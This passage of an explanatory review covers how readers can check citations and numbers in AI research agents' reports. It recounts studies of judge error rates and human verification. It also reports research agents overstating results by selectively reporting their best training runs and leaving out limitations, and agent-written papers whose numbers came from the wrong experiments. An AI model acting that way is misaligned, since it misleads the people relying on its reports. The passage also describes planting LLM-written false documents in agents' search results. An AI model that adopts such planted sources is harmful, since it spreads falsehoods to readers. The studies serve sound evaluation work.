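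The judge can also be wrong about text it has seen. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report an error rate. Leung and colleagues later tested eight models as judges on 624 citations from a report full of planted errors, using labels that a person had reviewed. The judges caught at least 86 percent of even the subtlest planted errors, but they also wrongly flagged 18 to 47 percent of the supported citations, depending on the model.

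These error rates make it possible to estimate how far a measured support rate could be from the true one:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − true rate) × miss rate

GPT-5.4-mini had a false alarm rate of 18 percent and a miss rate of about 14 percent. If the judge in the first study made errors at the same rates, GPT-5.4's measured support rate of 47.7 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 50 percent. If the judge instead matched GPT-OSS-120B, with rates of 47 and about 2 percent, the true rate would be about 90 percent. Neither estimate is a proper correction, because a report full of planted errors is unlike an ordinary one. The measured support rates are probably too low, but nobody can tell by how much.

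The samples also seem to be smaller than 130 questions, probably about 30 per model. The share of questions for which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3 or 96.7 percent, and neither of those figures is possible with 130 questions.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested two of the models under seven limits on the number of tool calls, which are actions such as running a search or opening a page.

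| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the score for support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude. The scores for links and topic stayed above 92 percent throughout. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more passages to keep apart is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page. More searching may also lead to sentences that combine several sources, which this scoring method penalizes. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

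The exact percentages are less certain than the downward trend. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each level, but Claude's scores at 50 calls (98.0 percent on topic and 61.2 percent supported) match 48 and 30 out of 49. With samples that small, a difference of a few points means little. GPT-5.4's score changed little between 10 and 100 calls, so the drop to 17 percent depends on a single setting. Claude's 54.2 percent in the main comparison is lower than its score at any search depth, which suggests that results also vary with the questions or the run.

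Several narrow questions may therefore produce more reliable citations than one broad question, although the study didn't test this.

### Why other audits get different rates

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search engines and research agents in August 2025. It reports that 40 to 80 percent of the research agents' citations were accurate, depending on the agent, meaning that the cited page supported the statement. OpenAI's agent scored 79 percent, You.com's 72, Microsoft's Copilot 62 and Perplexity's 58. Gemini's score is 50.3 percent in the results table but 40.3 percent in the text, so the bottom of the range is uncertain. The study left out the roughly 15 percent of pages that its program couldn't read. A language model judged whether the remaining pages supported the statements, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human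 checkers on 100 test cases.

The same study also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. For Perplexity it was 97.5 percent, even though 58 percent of the agent's citations were accurate. The agent supplied only about one citation for every five statements, so most of its text had no citation to test. That explains only part of the difference, because an accurate citation supports at least one statement. The two figures are consistent only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the researchers had excluded as irrelevant to the question.

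A low score for citation integrity can also mean that an agent rarely cites anything. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source agents scored about 5 and 1 out of 100, mainly for this reason. One of them still had the best factuality score of the three agents tested, 58 out of 100.

Even with identical claims and evidence, the share of claims flagged as unsupported depends on which model checks them. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes comments from the discussion site Reddit. They split its answers into single claims and had two models compare 2,000 of them with the underlying comments. MiniCheck, which was built for this task, flagged 28.8 percent as unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0 percent. Both flagged 8.7 percent, and at least one flagged 31.1 percent. GPT-4o-mini accepted about 70 percent of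 the claims that MiniCheck flagged. Goyal and colleagues conclude that these results can't establish the true rate of unsupported claims.

The rate of unsupported claims also depends on whether a study counts whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 test of seven models by Wu and colleagues. Between 50 and 90 percent of responses lacked full support from their sources, while about 30 percent of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search did. The two results are compatible. If each statement independently has a 30 percent chance of lacking support, a response with five statements has an 83 percent chance of containing at least one that does.

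Some well-known rankings measure more than whether sources support claims. *DeepResearch Bench* reports citation accuracy but also counts "effective citations", which rewards quantity. *DRACO* (2026), a test by Perplexity, grades reports on factual accuracy, depth, presentation and citation quality, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that sources support 70 percent of the claims. Perplexity's own agent came first in every category. Steel.dev, which lists DRACO scores from several sources, warns that changing the judge shifts them by 10 to 25 points.

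### Which comparisons hold

Comparisons within one study are the safest, because every system is tested with the same questions, rules and judge. In the Reddit audit, the two verifiers gave different overall rates of unsupported claims, but both found unsupported claims most often in answers about finance.

A ranking is also more convincing if different methods agree on it. OpenAI's research agent beat Google's by 71 to 55 percent in the comparison by Fan and colleagues and by 79 to 50 percent in the DeepTRACE table. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same order with newer models. They gave OpenAI's agent with GPT-6 an evidence score of 86 out of 100 and Google's with Gemini 3.7 Flash a score of 46. In PwC's agent, however, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same support rate. The difference between OpenAI's and Google's agents may therefore come from the search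 and writing software around the model.

It is riskier to compare any of these rates with the 17 percent error rate for citations in medical journals. In the journal studies, people read the sources and tested references where the authors had placed them. An AI judge that rejects up to half of the supported citations could make a report look much less accurate than an equally accurate journal article.

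Results for newer models are encouraging, but they don't show how often citations in research reports support the claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, 98 percent of Claude Opus 5's 658 clinical claims came with a quote that matched the source word for word, as did all 612 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims but only 34 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's. A matching quote shows that the passage exists, but the passage may still not support the claim.

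The evidence scores in CompareDR, which include 70 for Claude Opus 5 and 77 for Kimi K3, combine the quality of the sources with how well those sources support the report. These scores are less certain than the overall scores. The automated judge agreed with a human reviewer on which of two reports had better evidence in 59 percent of 80 pairs, compared with 86 percent for overall quality.

### Where support gets lost

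Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through three open-source research agents, which divide the work between a lead agent and sub-agents, as Anthropic's does. The researchers took sentences from each stage and compared them with the material that the stage had received. A sentence could fail in four ways:

- Nothing in the material fully supported it.
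- It relied on material that had no reference.
- It had no reference of its own.
- Its references covered only part of the material behind it.

A language model made these judgments and gave the same verdict as human checkers on 76 percent of 50 test sentences.

Summaries of a single page were the most reliable, with mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of sentences. Mistakes were much more common when systems combined several pages. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 62 percent of sentences summarizing all the results of a search had a mistake, as did 71 percent of sentences in the research notes.

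AI-Q's lead agent made mistakes in only 31 percent of its sentences, yet 85 percent of the errors in the final reports came from the lead agent. Many errors from earlier stages never reached the reports because the lead agent didn't use every note. About 31 percent of the lead agent's errors were claims it made up. In the rest, the information was in its notes, but the lead agent didn't give a complete reference for it or the notes had no reference.

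By these figures, the lead agent's citation mistakes account for more than half of the errors in AI-Q's reports. If a cited page doesn't contain a claim, another page the agent read may still support it, so the report's other references are worth checking. This doesn't hold for every system. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, the lead agent made mistakes in 92.5 percent of its sentences.

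To reduce unsupported claims, Hirsch and colleagues also told the lead agent not to use information without a reference and gave it original excerpts instead of the sub-agents' notes. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by only 5 percentage points, so the reader still has to do most of the checking.

### Tracing one claim by hand

One report in CompareDR, by Google's agent, is about removing alcohol from wine. According to the report, a machine called a spinning cone column works in two stages, at 26 to 32 and 35 to 45 degrees Celsius, and recovers the wine's aroma completely. The report cites a 2024 article in the journal *Beverages* on removing alcohol by vacuum distillation at very low temperature, with a technology called GoLo. The article is real and on the right topic.

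1. Split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately. Here there are four: two stages, the first temperature range, the second temperature range and complete recovery of the aroma. All four concern the spinning cone column, so that condition belongs to each part. If the reference comes at the end of a paragraph, decide which of the earlier sentences it is meant to cover.

2. Find the passage. Search the full text, not just the abstract, for a number or a term that is hard to paraphrase, such as "spinning cone" or "35". Look in the tables too, and try other forms of a number, such as "a quarter" for "25 percent". It can help to ask the research agent for the exact sentence it relied on and then search for that sentence in the source. If the passage only reports somebody else's finding, follow its reference to the original.

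3. Compare the passage with each part of the claim. The table lists four details that often change between a source and a report, with made-up examples.

| Detail | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Sales fell from 50 to 40 percent of the market | Sales fell by 10 percent |
| Population | Adults under 30 with asthma | People with asthma |
| Date | A survey from 2019 | "Most firms now use" |
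| Strength of wording | "Was associated with" | "Causes" |

4. Record a verdict for each part. "Supported" means that the passage states or clearly implies it. "Partly supported" means that the passage backs a narrower or weaker version. "Contradicted" means that the passage is about the same thing and disagrees. "Not found" means that the source has nothing on the point. If the page won't open, write that down instead, because nobody has checked the claim yet.

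In the wine example, the mismatch appears in the third step. Wu, Zhu and colleagues report that the article describes GoLo as a continuous process that has no moving parts and runs under different operating conditions. "Population" in the table can also mean equipment, and here the report cites a study of one machine to support a description of another. A newcomer can see this without knowing how either machine works, because the article's title names GoLo.

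The right verdict for the stages and temperatures is "not found" rather than "contradicted", because the different operating conditions in the article are for GoLo, not the spinning cone column. A spinning cone column may well work as the report describes, but this article is no evidence either way. For the claim about aroma, a reader should go to the passage itself, because the researchers note that their automated checker summarized that part of the article incompletely.

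The mismatch was easy to miss without opening the source. The AI judge in CompareDR first gave the report 4 out of 5 on one evidence criterion, then lowered the score to 3 after the article was checked. A reader who finds this mismatch can search the report's other references for "spinning cone" before giving up on the claim.

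## Errors that a citation check misses

A reader can check a claim against its cited page and still accept an error. The report's number may appear on the page but measure something else, or the page may be wrong. The report may also overstate what its sources show together, or leave out sources with conflicting findings.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The clearest evidence on misattributed numbers comes from AI agents that run their own experiments, because a checker can trace each number through their files. In a public test called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, audited the 135 resulting papers for integrity and passed only 21.

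*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined why the other papers failed. The judge almost never found open cheating, such as typing a desired result into the code. Usually the paper didn't match the work that had been done. The described method differed from the code in 52 percent of the judge's comparisons of the two, and 38 percent of its checks on where numbers came from failed. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. However, the pass rate depends on which model is the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed 6.

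The researchers also checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other figures that were not results. Another 158 came from the experiment the paper described, and 53 did not. Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, method or measure. The other 6 were missing from the files, though the agent may have computed some of them without saving them. After adjustment for how the researchers drew the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81 percent of the unsupported ones.

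| What went wrong | What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation (spread) of the errors in a different run |
| Wrong method | An accuracy score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the older method used for comparison |
| Wrong grouping | An average over three runs | The result of one run |
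| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for extra computing steps | A time of 1.57 seconds in a log |

Searching the files for a number misses most unsupported numbers. This check accepted 87 percent of them in one group of papers and 95 percent in the other. Numbers can also match by coincidence. When the researchers altered numbers slightly, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590, 88 percent of the altered numbers also appeared somewhere in the files.

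A long statistical report can contain "12 percent" many times, so finding a cited number in the source doesn't show that it means what the AI-written report says it means. The reader should also look at the row label, column heading and caption, then write one sentence stating what was measured, in whom, when and compared with what. If that sentence doesn't match the one in the AI-written report, the number is misattributed.

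### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It certifies the number only if the words and labels match well enough, and better than they do for ten slightly altered numbers. The table compares its results with the hand labels.

| | Not certified | Certified | Total |
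|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers | 46 | 7 | 53 |
| Supported numbers | 80 | 78 | 158 |
| Total | 126 | 85 | 211 |

A certificate is strong evidence that a number came from the right experiment, since 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92 percent) did. But 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers did too, so a reader who rejected every uncertified number would discard more sound numbers than wrong ones. In a third of the missed cases the researchers examined, the program had found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers.

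The same caution applies to checks by hand. A newcomer who can't find a number in a 200-page source should mark it "not verified" and look for another source. They shouldn't base a decision on the number in the meantime, but the failed search doesn't show that it is wrong.

A spot check should include a few minor numbers as well as decisive claims. GPT-6 Astra's audit covered only a few main numbers per paper, and Claude Opus 5.5, as one of the nine agents, did well on them. But the stricter program could certify only 14 percent of all the numbers in that agent's papers, compared with 63 and 76 percent for the two OpenAI agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent reported its main results more carefully than the rest, but they haven't confirmed this.

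### One misattributed number in full

Research agents that search the web make the same kind of mistake. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the study that used a test called FINDER to sort report failures into 14 kinds, describes a case from Google's agent. A user asked for the size of the Chinese market for carbon contact strips on metro and other urban trains. These strips wear out as they rub against the power line that supplies the train with electricity.

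The agent based its estimate on the assumption that an urban train needs new strips about six times a year, or once every 100,000 kilometers. It took that figure from a 2017 industry report, where it describes high-speed trains. A reader who searched the industry report for the figure would probably find it, but might not check what kind of train it describes.

A reader could suspect the error from simple arithmetic, even without the source. Six replacements a year, at 100,000 kilometers each, imply that a train travels 600,000 kilometers a year, or about 1,640 a day. Over an 18-hour day, it would have to average 91 kilometers per hour, including stops. A high-speed train might do this, but a metro train that stops every kilometer or two could not.

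The mistake matters because the market estimate is proportional to the number of replacements. If a metro train averages 35 kilometers per hour for 18 hours a day, it would cover about 230,000 kilometers a year and need new strips 2.3 times instead of six. The estimated market would then shrink by about 62 percent.

That smaller estimate isn't reliable either, because the figure of 100,000 kilometers per set of strips also comes from high-speed trains. Strips on metro trains may wear out faster or slower. The agent cited a 2023 paper on strip wear on a Guangzhou metro line but didn't use it for the estimate. That paper is about abnormal wear, so it may not give a typical figure. A newcomer can show that the market estimate has no sound basis, but would need maintenance data or a railway engineer to produce a better one.

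### Totals and averages that don't add up

Some errors are visible in the report itself. One report in the FINDER study stated that it would cover more than 25 tablet models, but its specification tables listed only 14. Its competitor comparison also discussed devices missing from those tables. A reader can find such errors by counting items, adding up columns and recalculating percentages when the report gives both underlying numbers.

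Averages can be impossible too. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 1/25 (0.04), so it can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.47. Psychologists call this check the GRIM test. A related program, statcheck, recalculates the results of statistical tests from the other numbers that a paper gives. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount that statcheck covered about 250,000 results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. A single inconsistency is thus common in human work as well, and may be only a typing error.

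These tests catch few misattributed numbers, because a real number from the wrong row can be consistent with the rest of the report. The contact strips were an exception because the agent gave both a yearly and a per-kilometer figure.

### False sources repeated faithfully

A report can describe a source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how readily research agents accept such sources. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents looked like scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and named institutions of high, medium or low standing.

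The researchers placed these documents among the search results of two open-source agents, each run on three language models. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7 percent did with a single document. Adding more raised the rate only slightly, to 58.3 percent with five.

The documents' appearance had a larger effect. With three documents, 61 percent of reports adopted the false conclusion if the documents looked like papers from a prestigious institution, compared with 46 percent for papers from an obscure institution and 37.5 percent for social media posts from a prestigious one. Timing had the largest effect. When the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, 85.5 percent of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 40.5 percent when they arrived before the research began. Later searches may have turned up evidence against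 the documents that arrived early.

Google's agent adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. The researchers had to supply these documents as local files, which an agent may have more reason to rely on than a web page.

These results show what can happen once an agent has found a convincing but false source. The figures aren't everyday error rates, because every test placed a false document within the agent's reach. Some of the false conclusions also concerned things that don't exist, so the agent was unlikely to find a page that contradicted them.

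Asking the agent to confirm important claims with independent sources helps somewhat. In one of the open-source agents, doing so cut the rate from 60–76 percent to 37–57 percent, depending on the language model. The reader still has to examine the sources behind decisive claims, and two tests can help.

**The reader should look up what others say about the source** by leaving the page and searching for the author, the institution and the title, along with words such as "retracted" or "criticism". In a trial run for the experiment, one document carried the byline of the "Yanjing International Finance Laboratory" and predicted rapid growth in China's trust industry. A real laboratory of that kind should appear on websites other than its own. The same search can turn up a better source. One report in the FINDER study repeatedly cited a little-known website for facts about Apple's Face ID, although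 Apple publishes its own technical description.

**Repeated claims may share one source.** Suppose a report cites three news articles and a blog for the claim that 40 percent of small firms have suffered a data breach. The reader can follow the links in each back to the original data. If all four lead to one survey that a security company ran among its own customers, the claim has only one source, and that company has a commercial interest in the result. If the links don't lead to any data, the reader has no evidence that anyone counted.

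### Open questions that sound already studied

Reports often state that earlier research has largely answered a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested such statements by giving six models 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results, so the questions should have looked open. Each model first answered an ordinary request to check whether anyone had studied the question, and in a separate session had to answer yes or no.

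GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "no" for 98 percent of the questions, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers stated plainly that the question was open. The other five models did so in 35 to 70 percent of theirs. The models typically called a question open but described related work as having already answered most of it. They rarely claimed outright that somebody had answered it.

One question was whether a model can use a handful of people's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol's answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy decisions and used much more of each person's history. Such exaggeration was common, and models were wrong in 34 of the 43 cases where they described a cited paper as nearly answering one of the 40 questions. They recognized 31 of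 those 34 errors when they checked the papers separately.

A newcomer can make the same comparison by splitting the question into setting, method, outcome and study design, then marking which of these the closest paper shares. If more than one differs, the paper isn't close to answering the question. It also helps to ask a model, in a new session, to say yes or no to whether any study has answered this exact question, and to name the study if so. Asking for the verdict at the start of an ordinary answer works less well. Doing so raised the share of plain answers only from 52 to 63 percent, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

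A claim that nobody has studied a question also needs checking. In another part of the experiment, Zyskind used questions that published papers had answered. When the list given to GPT-6 Astra included the paper that answered a question, the model always reported that the question had been studied. When the list lacked that paper, the model wrongly called 42 percent of the questions open.

Most of Zyskind's questions concern machine learning, and AI models classified the answers. The experiment used chat answers, so the rates may differ in long reports.

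### Results that sound better than they are

A write-up can also mislead even when each of its sentences is accurate. The research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better way to train language models, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but it also made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent.

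The agents' own write-ups looked better because both agents had repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own repeats at all. Both agents also barely acknowledged the existing methods they had built on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out how little the methods added.

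Reporting only the best of several runs can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a new method and the old one both score 50 on average, and chance moves each result by about 2 points (the standard deviation). The best of ten runs of the new method will score about 53 on average. A reader who sees only "53, up from 50" would think the new method works.

The experiment involved only two agents and one human method, so it can't show how common this is. An agent that summarizes other people's research has similar opportunities, because it can pick the best year, subgroup or outcome from a source. A newcomer can ask three things about any impressive result:

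- How many results did the source report, and is this one typical or the best?
- What is the comparison, and did both sides have the same time and money?
- Which limitations does the source mention that the AI-written report leaves out?

The source's results tables and limitations section usually answer these questions. Missing limitations are a common sign of overstatement. In the FINDER study, one report claimed that its model could identify financial risks in advance but didn't discuss how uncertain such predictions are.

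### What the report leaves out

Checking claims one at a time cannot reveal a missing topic. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that seven research agents found with those that experts had cited on the same topics. The best of the seven, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of the experts' papers. Three newer agents found at most 25 percent, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, many of them irrelevant.

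A report that leaves out a paper may still include its finding, because several papers may report the same one. Leaving out a whole topic is more serious. A newcomer can look for missing topics by comparing the report with a review article, which summarizes the research in a field. A search for the subject plus "systematic review" often finds one. The review should be recent, and its authors should not be the people whose work the AI-written report mainly cites. The reader lists the review's headings and marks those that the report covers.

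In the reflective roof paint example from the first section, a review article might have headings on summer cooling, winter heating, dirt and aging, and well-insulated buildings. If the AI-written report covers only summer cooling, the reader has three more topics to search for. Winter heating could reverse the report's conclusion, because the roof also reflects sunlight in winter, when the heat would be useful.

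The dates in the reference list can also point to errors. In the FINDER study, a user asked for a review of research from 2016 to 2025 on how genes move between species, but most of the report's sources were from 2015 or earlier. Review articles also become outdated, so the reader should search for studies published since the review.

### Errors that still need a specialist

The FINDER study sorts research agents' failures, including these errors, into categories. Its percentages are shares of all the failures the researchers recorded, not of reports or claims.

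| Error | Closest FINDER category | What a newcomer usually can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Misattributed number | Poor handling of information (2%) | Whether a number from one group also holds for another |
| Inconsistent totals | Failure to combine information (3%) | Which of two conflicting numbers is right |
| False or weak source | Failure to distinguish reliable sources (3%) or to verify them (9%) | Whether the source's methods are sound |
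| Open question reported as studied | None | Whether the difference between two studies matters |
| Overstated result | Lack of rigor (4%) | Whether the comparison was fair and the gain is large enough to matter |
| Omission | Too little searching (16%) | Whether the missing evidence would change the conclusion |

These errors may be more common than the small shares indicate. AI models did much of the sorting, with checks by human experts, and a misattributed number is hard to notice without opening the source.

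Invented content, the largest category at 19 percent, may also include false alarms. In a sample analysis from the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged dates in July 2025 as "entirely false future events", although the study appeared in December 2025. It also flagged a feature of the note-taking app Obsidian as invented, but the app introduced that feature in 2025.

Invented content is the largest category of error in the FINDER study, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in *Into the Unknown* that most unsupported numbers were real. The tasks probably explain the difference. FINDER's users sometimes asked for interviews or private data that the agents couldn't obtain, while the agents in *Into the Unknown* had files full of real results.

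A newcomer can often find an error without being able to tell how much it matters. The hardest case is research that passes every test here but doesn't answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. An outsider could have traced every number to the correct experiment without knowing whether the agents should have run a different one.

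## What ordinary readers catch when they check AI answers

The checks described so far find errors only if the reader does them well. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how well members of the public check AI answers against the sources. The researchers had planted the wrong answers, so they knew which errors people missed.

### One task with three kinds of help

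The 162 participants, all based in the United States, judged answers about three articles on threatened animals. The articles came from *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. A small open model extracted five answers from each article: the location of the study, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers generated plausible wrong versions and mixed them in. On average, 30 percent of the answers a participant saw were wrong.

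One article described an attempt to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. Feeding them cut the share of nests lost to predators from 53 to 22 percent. In the wrong version of this finding, breeding success rose 35 percent and predator sightings fell 70 percent.

A third of the participants could read and search the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw an explanation by an AI model. The last two groups could not open the article.

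| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted as right | 72% | 65% | 87% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in how often people accepted answers were too large for that. Because 70 percent of the answers were right, a perfect checker would have accepted 70 percent. People who saw the AI explanation accepted far more, and people who saw passages accepted slightly fewer.

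### How similar accuracy can hide missed errors

The averages make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught. For every 100 answers, 30 of them wrong:

wrong answers caught = (correct verdicts − answers accepted + 30) / 2

For the group with the AI explanation, that is (80.8 − 86.5 + 30) / 2, or about 12.

| Per 100 answers | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
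|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Misses | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| False alarms, out of 70 sound answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 17 | 19 |

People with the full article caught about 74 percent of the wrong answers, and people with passages caught about 81 percent. People with the AI explanation caught only about 41 percent, but their overall accuracy was close to that of the other groups because most answers were correct and they accepted nearly all of those.

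If only 10 percent of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the AI explanation would have looked like the best kind of help. Accuracy would have been about 92 percent with the explanation, 89 percent with the article and 84 percent with passages, but the group with the explanation would still have missed the most errors.

People judge answers faster with the AI explanation than with the full article, but the extra speed doesn't help them catch more errors. At the measured pace, a person with the AI explanation would judge about 142 answers in an hour, catching 17 errors and missing 25. A person with the full article would judge about 79, catching 17 errors and missing 6. A person with passages would judge about 109, catching 26 errors and missing 6. These are rough estimates because the researchers timed only the correct verdicts.

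Participants couldn't tell that they were missing more errors. Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. People with the explanation also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. The three groups were about equally accurate on locations and technologies, which are single facts. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. People with passages fell in between, though their difference from the full-article group could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But most of what a research agent writes is summary, and three paragraphs may not contain everything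 a summary covers.

### An explanation that argued for the answer

The main limitation is that the researchers instructed the explaining model to justify the answer it received, whether right or wrong, so the result doesn't apply to a model instructed to look for faults. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they thought they had a second opinion when they usually had an argument for the answer. In some cases the model explained why the answer was wrong despite its instructions, and the researchers kept those explanations.

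The experiment probably also overstates how much people catch in everyday reading. The researchers excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the article, passages or explanations. They used short articles for a general audience, which are easier to check than a technical paper. But the participants had no stake in the answers, and someone with a real decision to make might take more care.

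Explanations seem to do less harm when readers can easily open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen with a click. Two of the three groups also got an AI explanation that pointed to specific parts of those documents.

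Participants accepted 36 percent of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, and 32 or 39 percent when they saw one, depending on its type. These differences could be due to chance. But explanations made people less likely to open all of the evidence (55 to 57 percent, compared with 83 percent without one). Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's reasoning by reading the explanation.

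In the CSIRO experiment the explanation replaced the article, while here it came with the documents. That may account for the different results, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Participants in the fact-checking experiment could either use the AI's verdict or "do more research", so they could decline a wrong verdict without identifying the error. They also declined 27 percent of the correct verdicts.

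Where the evidence appeared probably affected how many people read it. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that people in an earlier experiment with ordinary web links clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

### References that reassure without being read

References can increase trust even if they are fake. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants rated search answers on nine subjects, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw AI answers with references, and others saw the same text without them.

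References raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was larger among people without a college degree, and it was clear for only three of the nine topics.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people trusted answers somewhat less when the references were bad. In March 2024, 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no references, one or five. Some people got relevant web pages as references, and others got random ones, which the system had found for other participants' questions. References raised the average rating by 0.39 points, but using random ones reduced that gain by 0.27, so answers with random references still scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. People trusted answers with five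 references no more than answers with one.

The results probably differ partly because the references were wrong in different ways. In the ChatGPT experiment, people could see a page's address by holding the mouse over the reference number. If somebody asked about the moon and the address belonged to a cooking site, the mismatch was obvious. An invented reference, like those in the consultancy reports, usually fits the topic, so nothing looks wrong until somebody searches for it.

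This can't be the whole explanation, because people looked at the address for only 10 percent of the answers with references. To account for the entire drop, those answers' ratings would have had to fall by almost 3 points. But answers whose random references people had checked still averaged 7.55, less than a point below the average for all answers with references.

The drop is also less certain than it seems. Ding and colleagues analyzed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, but each person gave ten. Some people rate everything highly, so the real margin of error is wider. Li and Aral compared each person's reactions to valid and invalid references and allowed for repeated ratings, so their result is more reliable for references that look plausible.

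Both experiments measured trust, which is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance, which is what people do with an answer. Neither experiment tested whether fake references led anyone to act on a false claim.

People may also check the wrong references. In the ChatGPT experiment, they tended to check the answers they trusted less, but a fake reference that fits its subject gives a newcomer little reason to doubt it.

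### How peer reviewers choose citations to check

Experienced readers can't check everything either. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), Fang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction. The interviewees checked only a few citations, mainly those that supported the central argument, such as the sources for the research problem and for the rival methods that a paper claimed to improve on. One reviewer estimated that only three to five citations out of a hundred might be truly important to a paper.

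The survey results were similar. Reviewers reported checking citations for methods most thoroughly, followed by those for comparisons. They paid little attention to citations for background or for data used for anything other than a comparison. Only 3 to 4 percent of those invited completed the survey, and they were describing their own habits, so actual checking may be less thorough.

Like reviewers, a newcomer can start with the citations that matter most. Reviewers judge importance by a paper's argument, but a newcomer should judge it by the decision at hand. Someone choosing a roof paint, for example, may care most about a cost figure that the report mentions only as background. Reviewers also skip passages that seem reasonable to them. A newcomer should not, because this works only for someone who knows what is reasonable in the field. Even the interviewees said they struggled with papers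 outside their own area.

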